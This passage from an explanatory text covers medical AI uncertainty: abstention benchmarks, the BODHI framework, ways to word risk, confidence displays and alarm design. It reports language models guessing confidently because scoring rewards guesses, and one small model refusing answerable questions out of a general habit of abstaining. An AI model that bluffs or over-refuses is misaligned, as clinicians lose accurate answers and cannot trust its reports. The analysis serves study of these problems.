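The classifiers described so far use a rule to decide when to abstain, by comparing their score with a cut-off. A chat system usually has no such rule and withholds an answer only by writing "I don't know" or asking for more information, so its abstentions depend on what training has made it likely to write.

### Why wrong answers sound as sure as right ones

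A language model gives each possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability. The software picks one token, usually from among the most likely, and shows the user only the text. Suppose the model has written "The most likely diagnosis is" and gives "pneumonia" a probability of 95 percent for one patient and 40 percent for another, with the rest spread over other diseases. If the software picks "pneumonia" both times, the two patients get the same sentence.

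Language models sound confident because of the text they are trained on. People who write textbooks and exam explanations mostly know the answer, and the model learns to write as they do whether or not it has learned the fact. The Brighter Side of News' *MIT researchers look to create a more ‘humble’ AI* mentions benchmarking work in which even accurate models expressed almost the same confidence in their right and wrong answers.

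Giving points only for correct answers also rewards guessing. On an exam of 100 questions with four options each, a model that knows 60 answers and guesses the other 40 at random gets about 10 of those right and scores about 70. If it writes "I don't know" for those 40, it scores 60 and ranks lower, although it has made no mistakes. Hippo Education's *Teaching AI to Think Like a Clinician* reports that OpenAI's researchers suggested training should instead penalise overconfidence and reward appropriate uncertainty.

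If each wrong answer lost a third of a mark, both strategies would score 60, but if it lost a full mark, the guesser would score 40. Chow's rule gives the best strategy, with losses measured in exam marks.

After a model has learned from text, developers usually train it further on people's ratings of its answers, a step called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, blame this step for the reluctance to abstain that they measured in 17 models. They didn't test this explanation, since all 17 had already been tuned to follow instructions, leaving no untuned versions for comparison. ICT&health's *Study: AI falls short in clinical reasoning despite exam success* provides some separate support, reporting that some tuning methods meant to make models "more helpful" increased their overconfidence.

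### Getting a confidence from the model

Developers can try several ways to recover the uncertainty that a model's answer doesn't show. The most direct is to read the token probabilities. If the question has options A to E, the developer looks at the probability of each letter when the model answers and treats the five numbers like a classifier's output, which can then be recalibrated or used for conformal prediction.

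This works less well for free text, because the probability is divided among different wordings of the same answer, such as "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction". It also requires access to the model's probabilities, which OpenAI does not release for its reasoning models (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026, *Knowing When to Abstain*). Even when available, the probabilities can be useless. GPT-4o's conformal sets contained about 2.5 of the five options on average when it answered licensing exam questions directly, but all five on every question when it first reasoned step by step.

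A second method is to ask the model how sure it is, from 0 to 100. Any chat system will give a number, but that number is also generated text, and training may have taught the model which numbers people usually write rather than how often its own answers are right. Machcha and colleagues cite 2022 work showing that models can sometimes predict whether their own answers are correct if asked in the right format.

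A third method is to ask the model the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Suppose ten attempts give pneumonia six times, heart failure three times and a blood clot once. When different wordings of the same diagnosis are grouped together, the entropy of the answers is 1.3 bits, compared with 0 if all ten had agreed. This method needs no access to the model's internals, but it takes ten times as much computation as asking once. Like an ensemble, it misses errors that all the attempts share, as when the model fills a gap in the patient's history with the same assumption each time.

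According to Machcha and colleagues, stated confidence and agreement between answers are hard to standardise or compare across models. Before using either, a hospital would have to check it against known outcomes, as it would any other risk score.

### Questions with the key facts removed

A model can also be confident about a question that nobody could answer safely. To test for this, Machcha and colleagues built MedAbstain from two collections of multiple-choice medical questions. They had GPT-4.1-mini delete the details needed to reach the right answer. They gave models both the complete and incomplete questions, each with and without an option to abstain.

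Human annotators checked a sample of the incomplete questions. They rated the importance of the missing details at 2.4 on average, on a scale from 1 (irrelevant) to 3 (essential), and thought abstaining was the right response in 77.6 percent of cases. They agreed with 71.4 percent of the models' abstentions (precision), but the models abstained in only 13.2 percent of the cases where the annotators thought they should (recall).

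The precision is weaker evidence than it seems for Machcha and colleagues' conclusion that models rarely abstain unnecessarily, because random abstentions would have been justified 77.6 percent of the time. The sample appears to have been very small. All the published figures fit a set of 49 questions, 38 of which called for abstention, with the model abstaining 7 times, 5 of them justifiably. If that was the sample, the true precision could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 92 percent, and the true recall from 6 to 27 percent, which is poor even at the top of the range.

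Model size, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning generally made little difference to how often models abstained. The tables for the licensing exam questions show no abstentions in any condition for four GPT models, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. This may reflect how the study recorded the answers, since GPT-4o did abstain in Guo and colleagues' tests.

### Changing the wording of the way out

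Guo and colleagues took the opposite approach in CLEAR, published in May 2026. They left the question complete but replaced the correct option with "None of the above", "I don't know" or "I need assistance", and they also varied the number of wrong options. They tested 15 open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, plus GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, the newest of the 17.

The hardest questions came from *JAMA* Clinical Challenges, a series of real cases that end by asking what the doctor should do next. With three wrong options and one way out, GPT-5.2 chose the way out this often:

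| Way out | Chosen by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---:|
| "None of the above" | Just over 50% |
| "I don't know" | 25% |
| "I need assistance" | 20% |

GPT-4o chose "None of the above" only 30 percent of the time, compared with the 25 percent expected from picking at random. In the remaining cases, it chose one of the wrong actions.

The drop from 50 to 25 percent reflects more than a failure to admit ignorance. "None of the above" was factually correct because the researchers had removed the right answer. A model that recognised the case and detected that the right action was missing had good reason to choose it, whereas "I don't know" would have been inaccurate. Choosing a wrong action was still worse than either answer, and GPT-5.2 did so more often when "I don't know" was the only alternative.

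Another of the experiments avoided this problem by instructing the models to choose "None of the above" if they could confidently rule out every option, and "I don't know" if they were not certain enough to decide. On the *JAMA* cases, the models chose "I don't know" 5 percent of the time on average and a wrong action 71 percent of the time. GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" in fewer than 1 percent of cases on all three sets of questions.

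Adding the option also had inconsistent effects. When GPT-5.2 answered directly, the option raised wrong choices by 3 percent on the *JAMA* cases and lowered them by 2 percent on the licensing questions. When the model reasoned step by step first, both effects reversed. Only four of the 17 models moved some of their other choices to "I don't know", as one would expect. Developers therefore can't assume that adding an "unsure" option will make a system safer, and have to test it with the model and instructions they plan to use.

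Guo and colleagues call the gap between accuracy and abstention the "humility deficit" and report that it generally widens as models get larger. This is partly a result of how the gap is measured. The smallest models were close to guessing even when the right answer was available, so their low accuracy left little room for a gap. GPT-5.2 abstained more often than the older GPT-4o under the "None of the above" wording, so abstention does not always get worse in newer models. Neither MedAbstain nor CLEAR covers later models such as ChatGPT-5.5, so their percentages should not be applied to current products.

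### Making "I don't know" a tested skill

In *Can AI Say "I Don't Know"?*, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in May 2026, Sikora, Celi and Abdulnour propose that a medical AI should be able to abstain and that hospitals should check whether it does. According to CancerConnect's summary, health systems could record how often an AI expresses uncertainty and compare that with its accuracy and patient outcomes. They might want more caution for serious decisions, such as choosing a cancer treatment.

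In *Can AI Say “I Don’t Know” in Clinical Medicine?*, a commentary on the article, Monnerat lists four things to test for: missing data, conflicting evidence, questions outside the system's scope and low confidence. Someone then has to decide who reviews the cases the system flags and how quickly. Monnerat also asks whether appropriate uncertainty should become a required endpoint when developers validate clinical AI.

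Such a requirement would need at least two numbers, the share of abstentions that were justified and the share of unanswerable cases in which the system abstained. A hospital would have to compare the first number with the result of abstaining at random. If it tracked only how often a system said "I don't know", it could not tell a careful system from one that says it indiscriminately. Deleting details, as MedAbstain does, or answers, as CLEAR does, would be an easy way to produce unanswerable cases, although neither method covers conflicting evidence.

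### The "humble AI" framework

Celi is also the senior author of BODHI, an MIT-led framework that tries to produce this behaviour in existing models. Its design paper, *Beyond overconfidence* (January 2026), argues that curiosity and humility should be central to how medical AI works. Arslan and colleagues (2026) report the measurements in *An Engineering Framework for Curiosity Driven and Humble AI in Clinical Decision Support*.

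BODHI changes the instructions given to a model, with no retraining. As The Brighter Side of News describes it, the model goes through each case twice. On the first pass it classifies the task, estimates its own uncertainty, lists missing information, writes one or two clarifying questions and notes any warning signs that call for a human. On the second pass it writes the reply that the clinician sees. A grid on Critical Data's *BODHI Framework*, the project's own page, determines what kind of reply that should be:

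| | Simple case | Complex case |
|---|---|---|
| Model confident | Proceed and monitor | Stay watchful and consider alternatives |
| Model uncertain | Clarify and review | Escalate to a human expert |

The researchers tried it on 200 cases from HealthBench Hard, the difficult part of a benchmark that OpenAI built with 262 doctors. They ran each case five times with two small models:

| | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
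|---|---:|---:|
| Asked clarifying questions, before | 7.8% | 0.0% |
| Asked clarifying questions, with BODHI | 97.3% | 73.5% |
| Overall score, before | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| Overall score, with BODHI | 19.1% | 2.2% |
| Change in communication quality | About −12 points | About −12 points |

The first gain mostly shows that the models followed instructions, because BODHI tells them to write clarifying questions for every case. At a rate of 97 percent, they can hardly be distinguishing cases that need a question from those that do not. The rise in the overall score is better evidence because that score also covers accuracy and completeness, but it was still low. For comparison, *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (2025), written by the developers of a clinical assistant called DR.INFO, reports that the assistant scored 51 percent on the full set of 1,000 hard cases. The benchmark's scores also come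 from an AI model, GPT-4.1, according to The Decoder.

Arslan and colleagues report very large effect sizes, including a Cohen's d of 11.56 for GPT-4.1-mini's overall score. Cohen's d is the difference between two mean scores divided by the standard deviation. Here it implies a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, which is so small that it probably describes the variation between the five repeat runs. If so, the large value shows that the result was repeatable but doesn't measure how much it would help a patient.

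The researchers regard the loss in communication quality as an expected trade-off, because confident statements sound more polished than hedged ones. Choi (2026), in *When humility becomes code*, adds that benchmarks may have been rewarding the behaviour that makes clinical AI risky. The replies may also have become harder to use, and only a test with clinicians could show which explanation is right. MIT News' *How to create “humble” AI* says that the team is preparing to introduce the framework to clinicians in the Beth Israel Lahey Health system.

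Choi's deeper worry is that a model can learn to use humble phrases merely as a signal. BODHI is exposed to this risk because its grid relies on the model's own estimate of its confidence. If that estimate hardly differs between right and wrong answers, the framework will attach caution to the wrong cases. Other work also casts doubt on whether instructions are enough. *Study Finds AI Still Falls Short on Safety* (UVA Research News, 2026) reports that telling 16 models to behave safely brought limited and inconsistent improvements, though the study measured things like privacy and fairness. Developers can instead train the model for the task. *The value of doubt* (Sui, Rosen and colleagues, 2026) describes ConfiDx, a language model trained to recognise cases with too little clinical data for a definite diagnosis.

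### Too much doubt

A system can also abstain too readily. In MedAbstain, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, answered 53 percent of the complete licensing questions correctly when it had to choose an answer. When it could abstain, it did so on 60 percent of the questions, and its accuracy fell to 27 percent. Wrong answers also fell, from 47 to 13 percent, so a hospital might accept fewer correct answers if its main priority was avoiding errors.

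But the model's abstentions were poorly targeted. Abstaining at random on 60 of every 100 questions would have lost about 32 correct answers, and the model lost 26. Deleting the key details raised its abstention rate only from 60 to 71 percent. In a clinic, most of its referrals would have come from a general habit of abstaining, and staff would have worked on many questions that the model could have answered. Showing it a few worked examples cut abstention on complete questions to 17 percent and brought accuracy back to 46 percent, so the habit depended heavily on the prompt.

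Needless clarifying questions cause a similar problem. A doctor who has already recorded the patient's medicines will become frustrated with a system that asks for them, and may start to skip its questions, including the useful ones.

### From exam options to conversation

It is also uncertain how well multiple-choice tests predict what a model will do in conversation, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge. A patient who describes chest pain doesn't supply a list of answers that includes "I don't know". The list may make abstention easier by showing that it is allowed, but it may also make it harder, because the model cannot ask a question, name two possibilities or give advice that depends on a test result, as a careful doctor might.

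The evidence from freer formats is similar, at least for older and smaller models. Before BODHI, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini could reply to the HealthBench cases in any form, but they almost never asked for more information. Xi (2026), in *Large language models (LLMs) performed poorly in navigating early clinical diagnostic uncertainty*, describes a study of 21 models on 29 written cases. Mass General Brigham reports that all of them reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90 percent of the time when they had all the relevant information, but did poorly at the earlier steps. One of the researchers told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that the models were often much better at naming the final diagnosis than at keeping a broad list of possibilities open.

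A model could be good at keeping a list of possibilities open but bad at declining to answer, or the reverse. The most useful check would give the same models the same incomplete cases as multiple-choice questions and as conversations with a patient, to see whether those that choose "I don't know" in the first format also stop to ask for the missing fact in the second.

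## Putting uncertainty into words, numbers and displays

Once a system has estimated a risk, or found a reason to withhold its estimate, its designers have to put the result into a message. Suppose a ward tool estimates that a patient has a 12 percent chance of developing sepsis within a day. The designers could show this in several forms, each of which leaves the reader guessing about something:

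| Form | Example | What the reader has to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | "Sepsis risk 12%" | Which patients and what period the figure covers |
| Natural frequency | "12 of 100 patients with these readings developed sepsis within a day" | How well the tool knows the rate |
| Range | "9 to 15%" | Why the range is wide or narrow |
| Category or colour | "Moderate risk", or an amber bar | Where the limits of the category lie |
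| Phrase | "Possible sepsis" | The number behind the word |
| Competing options | "Sepsis, dehydration or a drug reaction" | How likely each one is |
| Missing information | "No blood count available" | Whether the result would matter |

### Percentages, frequencies and ranges

A percentage alone is short and easy to compare with a threshold, but readers may not know what it is a percentage of. "AI confidence 80%" could be the patient's chance of having the disease, the share of the tool's answers that are right, or a raw score that matches neither.

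A natural frequency counts people, so the designer has to specify which people. It also makes some calculations easier. The 2021 Michigan sepsis study found a base rate of 6.6 percent, a sensitivity of 33 percent and a false alarm rate of 17 percent among patients without sepsis. Few people could work out from those percentages how likely a patient with an alert is to have sepsis. In frequencies, 66 of every 1,000 hospital stays involved sepsis and 22 of those had an alert, as did 159 of the other 934. So 22 of the 181 alerts, or about 12 percent, were correct.

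In *Using Natural Frequencies to Improve Diagnostic Inferences*, Hoffrage and Gigerenzer (1998) found that doctors reasoned correctly on about one in ten diagnostic problems stated in percentages and on nearly half of those stated in natural frequencies. The advantage may be smaller for a message that already gives the final figure, because the reader doesn't have to combine any numbers.

A range shows how precisely the rate has been estimated. If 48 of 400 similar patients developed sepsis, the rate is 12 percent and the 95 percent interval runs from about 9 to 15 percent. If only 6 of 50 did, the rate is the same but the interval runs from about 6 to 24 percent. A hospital that acts on any risk above 5 percent would act the same way on both ranges, so the width is a distraction. If the hospital acts only above 20 percent, the second range is a reason to find out more because it includes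 that threshold.

Readers can mistake a range for a forecast that the patient's condition will fluctuate. The range also covers only the error that comes from counting few patients, so if the new patient is unlike all 50, the true risk could lie well outside it.

### Words such as "possible"

Electrocardiogram machines, which record the heart's electrical activity, often print a hedged diagnosis. *Artificial Intelligence Detection of Occlusive Myocardial Infarction from Electrocardiograms Interpreted as “Normal”* lists examples from real recordings, including "possible acute pericarditis" and "Consider subendocardial injury". One doctor may read "possible" as a 10 percent chance and another as a 50 percent chance, and neither can tell from the printout that they disagree.

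Words can also mislead nearly everyone in the same direction. Knapp, Raynor and Berry (2004), in *Comparison of Two Methods of Presenting Risk Information to Patients about the Side Effects of Medicines*, described a side effect to patients either as "common" or as affecting 2.5 percent of people. Patients who read the word estimated its likelihood at 34 percent on average, compared with 8 percent for those who read the number, which was still too high. A designer who wants to keep a familiar word can print the number beside it.

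Chat systems hedge in whole sentences. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search tool. When the tool's answers opened with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and gave more correct answers. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects in the same direction, which were not statistically significant.

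Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* that people overestimated how often the models were right, and that longer answers raised people's confidence without being more accurate. Rewording the answers to match the model's internal confidence narrowed the gap between perceived and actual accuracy. This is hard to do in practice because the hedges have to vary with the model's confidence, and hedging every answer doesn't help readers tell good answers from bad ones.

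### Labels and grades of confidence

A category label leaves out both the underlying number and its uncertainty, and people can keep following a wrong label even when they see evidence against it. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked 105 physicians to treat 60 fictitious patients with an experimental drug. An AI had supposedly labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as not very sensitive. The labels were meaningless, since 70 percent of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20 percent without it. The physicians saw each outcome right after each decision.

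The physicians gave the drug to 89 percent of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56 percent of the others. They then rated its effectiveness at 70 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the correct rating for both was 50. In a second experiment the drug had no effect, but the physicians still trusted the labels and failed to notice that it didn't work. These results show that a label alone can mislead physicians, but Vinas and colleagues did not test whether adding a probability or a warning would prevent this.

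Some products attach a confidence grade to the label, which is useful only if the grades separate good answers from bad ones. The ECG study mentioned above also tested an AI on 96 recordings taken before patients had treatment to reopen a blocked heart artery. The AI identified a blockage in 72 recordings, 62 with high confidence, 6 with medium and 4 with low. When almost every answer has the top grade, the grade adds little. The AI also labelled 13 recordings "Not OMI with high confidence", meaning it detected no heart attack from a blocked artery.

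The confidence grades seem more informative in *Computer-aided diagnosis system for predicting deeply invasive colorectal cancer*, where the system correctly classified 95.3 percent of the lesions it graded with high confidence and 78.2 percent of the rest. But the published sensitivities imply that only 31 of the 303 lesions were deeply invasive. Classifying every lesion as not deeply invasive would have been correct 89.8 percent of the time, slightly above the system's overall 89.1 percent. The high-confidence group may therefore have consisted mostly of lesions that were easy to rule out, and an endoscopist would need to know how many deeply invasive cancers the system missed when its confidence was high.

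Polyps are a good test for confidence displays because an endoscopist who is sure a small polyp is harmless can leave it in place. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, describe a trial in which experienced endoscopists identified the type of polyp correctly 75.2 percent of the time and the AI 71.6 percent. When the two agreed, accuracy was 78.1 percent, so agreement was a weak sign of reliability.

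The effect on endoscopists' own confidence is less clear. In a pooled analysis of 11 studies cited by Baydili and colleagues, AI help did not increase the share of polyps that endoscopists diagnosed with high confidence, although it cut wrong predictions by about 12 percent in relative terms. *Advancements in real-time oncology diagnosis* describes a trial in which confidence did rise. In both cases, the researchers measured how sure endoscopists felt, not what they do when they see how sure the AI is.

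### Lists of competing diagnoses

A list of possible diagnoses looks like an honest way to show doubt and resembles how doctors reason. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), tested such a list with 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 real cases from scans and short descriptions. One group worked alone. The other groups saw GPT-4's advice as a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five with a short justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

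| Advice shown | AI's first choice correct | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | +5.0 points (not significant) |
| List of five | 65% | +2.5 points (not significant) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points |

The list's poor results may come partly from the advice itself. The first item was correct in 13 of the 20 cases, compared with 16 for the step-by-step version. The right diagnosis was somewhere on the list in 16 cases, but radiologists still had to pick it out. They could use the order of the items and the short justifications, which in the published example contain phrases such as "less likely" but no probabilities. A list might work better if it gave frequencies or named the test that would distinguish the top two diagnoses.

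### What clinicians do when the system states its certainty

Research on medical AI has mostly examined questions other than how to communicate uncertainty. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed experiments published up to May 2025 in which at least 30 health professionals used an AI tool, in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*. Of the 45 experiments that qualified, 34 looked at the user's expertise and 19 at explanations. Only two tested the effect of showing how certain the tool is, and the review describes none that tested telling clinicians what data the tool lacked. The review excluded 222 studies with too few participants, so smaller experiments on showing certainty may exist.

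The first of the two, *SPICED-ACS* (Knoery, Bond and colleagues, 2019), is an online survey in which 91 doctors, nurses and ambulance staff judged whether each of 36 ECGs showed a STEMI, a heart attack that needs urgent treatment. Most of the ECGs came with the words "Computer certainty index for a STEMI is" and a percentage, which the researchers generated at random within a low, medium or high band. The accuracy figures below are calculated from the published counts and odds ratios.

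| Certainty shown | Judgements | Correct |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 727 | 79% |
| Low (0 to 20%) | 815 | 81% |
| Medium (30 to 60%) | 906 | 75% |
| High (80 to 100%) | 814 | 65% |

Participants in Knoery and colleagues' study were right less often with a certainty index (73.7 percent of judgements) than without one (79.0 percent). Knoery and colleagues nevertheless conclude that showing the index improved accuracy, and Jackson's review repeats this conclusion.

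The fall at high certainty is the study's best-known result, and the researchers suggest automation bias as a possible cause. This could explain the fall, because two thirds of the ECGs showed no STEMI, so a high figure would often have been wrong and anyone influenced by it would have made more mistakes. However, participants did about equally well whether the index was correct or incorrect, which is odd if they were following it. The counts also suggest that each ECG kept the same band for every participant, so the ECGs with high figures may have been harder to read.

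The wording was also a problem, because a 10 percent certainty "for a STEMI" could mean low confidence in the reading or fairly high confidence that there is no STEMI. The researchers interpret a low index as a sign of doubt that makes people look harder, but they also count a low index as correct when the ECG shows no STEMI.

In the other certainty study, from 2024, 220 American physicians each reviewed eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI. The advice was correct for six of them, and each piece came with a randomly chosen confidence figure between 65 and 94 percent. To explain the advice, some physicians were shown a box around the important part of the X-ray, and others were shown a typical example of the suggested disease for comparison.

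The stated confidence had no significant effect on how sure physicians were of their diagnosis or how useful they found the advice. But when the advice was correct, it changed which explanation worked better. Physicians who were not radiologists did better with the box than with the other explanation only when the stated confidence was high, and radiologists only when it was low. Jackson and colleagues summarise this as experts benefiting from explanations of uncertain advice, but every physician saw an explanation, so the study did not compare having one with having none. The boxes were also drawn more precisely at high confidence, so the stated confidence was not the only thing that changed.

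A more basic limitation of both studies is that the figures were invented. In the X-ray study, at least, they were designed so that a high figure was no more likely than a low one to accompany a correct answer. A sensible clinician who learned this would ignore them. The experiments can show how people react to unreliable figures, but not whether reliable ones help, which is what a hospital that has calibrated its tool needs to know. Knoery and colleagues cite some encouraging evidence from aviation, a flight-simulator experiment in which continually updated information about a system's confidence helped pilots avoid stalling.

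### Why an explanation is no substitute

An explanation gives the reasons for one answer, while a statement of uncertainty indicates how often similar answers are wrong. A system can explain a wrong answer convincingly. When the radiology model described earlier mistook an apple-shaped object for a prosthesis, its map of influential regions highlighted the right place but did not indicate that the label was wrong.

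*Fool Me Once?* (2024) tested this kind of mismatch and found that correct explanations misled people into agreeing with incorrect AI answers. In the chest X-ray study, physicians settled on the AI's answer faster when they saw a box, whether the advice was right or wrong. When it was wrong, they diagnosed correctly only about a quarter of the time with either kind of explanation. DHInsights (2026) describes an August 2026 study in *Nature Medicine* in which explanations sometimes did more harm than good when primary care doctors and members of the public judged images of skin lesions.

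Jackson's review found the same inconsistency. Explanations improved performance in five of the 13 experiments that tested this, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. One of the five that found an improvement, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, gave participants only correct advice, so it could not have detected the harm a persuasive explanation can do when the AI is wrong.

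Trust is an even poorer measure of success, because higher trust helps only when the advice is reliable. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, a systematic review, found that explanations were associated with higher trust in four of seven imaging studies. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, clinicians trusted a tool slightly less when the screen included figures on its performance (4.65, compared with 4.95 for a standard symptom score). The lower trust was an improvement if the figures gave them a more accurate idea of the tool's limits.

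Explanations are still useful because they give an expert something to check. The step-by-step reasoning in Spitzer's experiment set out claims that a radiologist could compare with the scan, which is probably why it helped despite GPT-4's errors. Developers might also be able to turn some explanations into a measure of uncertainty. *The Association Between Heatmap Position and the Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence* found that four polyp systems were more accurate when the highlighted area covered more of the polyp. If a system shows only the heatmap, each endoscopist has to guess how much overlap is enough. A developer could instead use the overlap to estimate the chance of an error, but would have to calibrate that estimate like any other.

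### Rewriting a "low risk" result

Suppose a ward tool displays "Sepsis risk: low" for a patient whose blood count has not come back. The tool has past records of 400 patients with similar readings and the same result missing, of whom 8 developed sepsis within 12 hours. The average on the ward is 4 in 100. A fuller message could read:

> About 2 in 100 patients with similar readings develop sepsis in the next 12 hours (likely range 1 to 4), compared with a ward average of 4 in 100. This estimate is based on the patient's medical history and their pulse, temperature, blood pressure and breathing rate at 14:00. The blood count is missing, and new confusion and illnesses other than sepsis were not assessed. An abnormal blood count or faster breathing would change the estimate. Send the blood sample now and check the new estimate when the result arrives. If the patient looks worse or you are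 worried, examine them at once, whatever the estimate.

The evidence for these elements is uneven:

| Element | Support |
|---|---|
| A number instead of "low" | Experimental: patients misjudged "common" far more than 2.5 percent |
| A frequency | Experimental, but for calculating a risk rather than reading a finished one |
| Range and ward average | Reasonable only |
| What the estimate rests on | Reasonable only; experiments on explanations give mixed results |
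| What the tool did not assess | Reasonable only; the experiment on deferral did not compare wordings |
| What would change the estimate | Reasonable only |
| What to do next | Experimental for compliance: one study in Jackson's review found that instructions increased agreement with the AI more than neutral information did |

The last row is also a reason for care, because an instruction that makes people more likely to follow good advice may also make them more likely to follow bad advice. Here the next steps are a blood test and, if anyone is worried, an examination, so following them does little harm if the estimate is wrong. An instruction to start or stop a treatment would need much stronger evidence.

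Few nurses will read the whole message for every patient on a ward, so the first line has to make sense on its own. That is why it includes both the estimate and the fact that the blood count is missing. The rest can be one tap away, as long as the short version isn't cut back to "low".

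## Setting and grading alerts

A well-worded message can still fail if it arrives among dozens that needed no action, so designers also have to decide when a system may interrupt someone and how forcefully.

### How a threshold creates interruptions

Comparing the consequences of a miss and a false alarm can help designers choose an alert threshold, as it does for referrals. But this comparison covers one alert at a time, and the person on duty receives all of them.

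Suppose a system runs ten independent checks on a patient, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm per shift. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. A nurse with five such patients has a 92 percent chance of at least one per shift and will get 2.5 on average. To reduce the chance for one patient to 5 percent, each check would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.5 percent, and thresholds that strict would miss more real problems.

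Real checks are rarely independent. Pain, for example, can raise both pulse and breathing rate. False alarms then cluster in fewer patients, which lowers the 40 percent figure but leaves the average number of alarms the same.

A score that hovers near the threshold can also trigger several alerts for one patient, as the sepsis model's did. With a threshold of 20, successive scores of 19, 21, 19 and 22 produce two alerts although the patient has barely changed. A designer can require the score to stay above the threshold for a set time, but this also delays real warnings. The designer can instead block new alerts until the score has fallen to, say, 15, but then the system won't issue another alert if a patient improves only to 16 and gets worse again.

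### Alarm fatigue

Hospital staff hear far more alarms than these examples suggest. In a study published in 2014, Drew and colleagues counted 2,558,760 alarms from patient monitors in five American intensive care units over 31 days. Most appeared only on a screen, but 381,560 were audible, or 187 per bed per day. At that rate, a nurse with two patients would hear one about every four minutes. The researchers also examined 12,671 audible alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and judged 89 percent false.

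Alarm fatigue means that people respond to alarms more slowly, or not at all, after many earlier alarms have needed no action. Accurate alarms can also contribute to it. If a patient's pulse rises one beat per minute above the limit and then falls back, the measurement is correct, but the nurse has nothing to do.

### Compliance and reliance

Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance means not checking when it is silent. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* attributes this distinction to Meyer. In theory, compliance should depend on how often alarms are right (the positive predictive value) and reliance on how often silence is right (the negative predictive value). Raising the alarm threshold should therefore increase compliance and reduce reliance.

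In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tested the idea with people flying simulated drones. Participants had to complete a mission, watch the ground and keep track of the aircraft's condition. One group had no automatic monitor, another had a perfect one, and two had monitors that were 60 percent reliable, one prone to false alarms and the other to missed faults. The researchers tracked where the pilots looked, since a pilot who relies on a monitor's silence has less reason to check the gauges. They report results consistent with the distinction between compliance and reliance.

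In other experiments, the effects of false alarms and misses overlapped. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) asked in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* whether false alarms are worse than misses. In the journal version, published the next year, they reported that false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, while misses reduced only reliance. In other studies, both kinds of error affected both behaviours, but false alarms did more damage to compliance and misses more to reliance.

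False alarms may have a wider effect than misses because they are easier to notice. A nurse who reaches the bedside and finds a well patient knows at once that the alarm was wrong, and may conclude that the whole system is poor. A miss may be discovered hours later or never. Misses could therefore reduce reliance less in a hospital than in a laboratory, where participants often learn quickly what they missed. Hospital staff would then trust a quiet monitor more than they should.

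People ignore fewer unreliable alarms if they can check them. In laboratory experiments where no more than half the alarms were real, most participants ignored many of them. They ignored far fewer when they had access to information about whether an alarm was valid, even when checking took effort. The effect depended on how much other work participants had, so it might be smaller on a busy ward.

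### Grading by likelihood

A likelihood alarm has several levels, each indicating a different chance that the problem is real. Suppose a ward tool with one low threshold sends 100 alerts a week, of which 20 are real. Adding a second, higher threshold could divide the same alerts like this:

| Level | Alerts | Real | Positive predictive value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| High likelihood | 25 | 15 | 60% |
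| Low likelihood | 75 | 5 | 7% |

Nurses could go to the 25 high-likelihood patients at once and check the other 75 on their next round. The tool would have missed five of the real cases with only the high threshold, and nurses could not have told the 60 percent alerts from the 7 percent ones if it had used only the low threshold.

According to Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019), earlier research found that people performed better with three-level alarms than with ordinary alarms set at a low threshold. Their responses differed more between alert levels, and they were better at telling true alerts from false ones. Zirk and colleagues tested a four-level alarm, partly because users might simplify their task by treating two of the low levels alike. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk also compared three- and four-level alarms with an ordinary alarm in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus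 Binary Alarm Systems*. An extra level is probably worth adding only if it calls for a different action.

### Grading by urgency

IEC 60601-1-8, the international standard for alarms on medical electrical equipment, grades alarms by urgency instead of likelihood. The manufacturer considers how serious the harm could be if nobody responds, and how soon it could occur:

| Possible harm | Immediate | Prompt | Delayed |
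|---|---|---|---|
| Death or irreversible injury | High | High | Medium |
| Reversible injury | High | Medium | Low |
| Minor injury or discomfort | Medium | Low | Low or no alarm |

"Immediate" means the harm could develop before anyone would usually have time to prevent it. "Prompt" means there is usually just enough time to prevent it. A flashing red light indicates high priority and a flashing yellow one indicates medium priority.

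A high-priority alarm can still be unlikely to be correct. A monitor that detects no heartbeat has to sound its most urgent alarm, even though the cause may be a loose electrode. A single colour cannot convey both how quickly the nurse should respond and how likely the alarm is to be correct.

The standard also separates physiological alarms, which relate to the patient, from technical alarms, which relate to the equipment or the alarm system itself, such as those for a detached electrode or a failing battery. Technical alarms have priorities too, because a failing ventilator battery can be as dangerous as a change in the patient's condition. In the American count, 791,632 alarms, or 31 percent, were technical. If these have a separate signal, staff know that something needs repair and that the patient may be unmonitored until they fix it.

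### AI Consult's three colours

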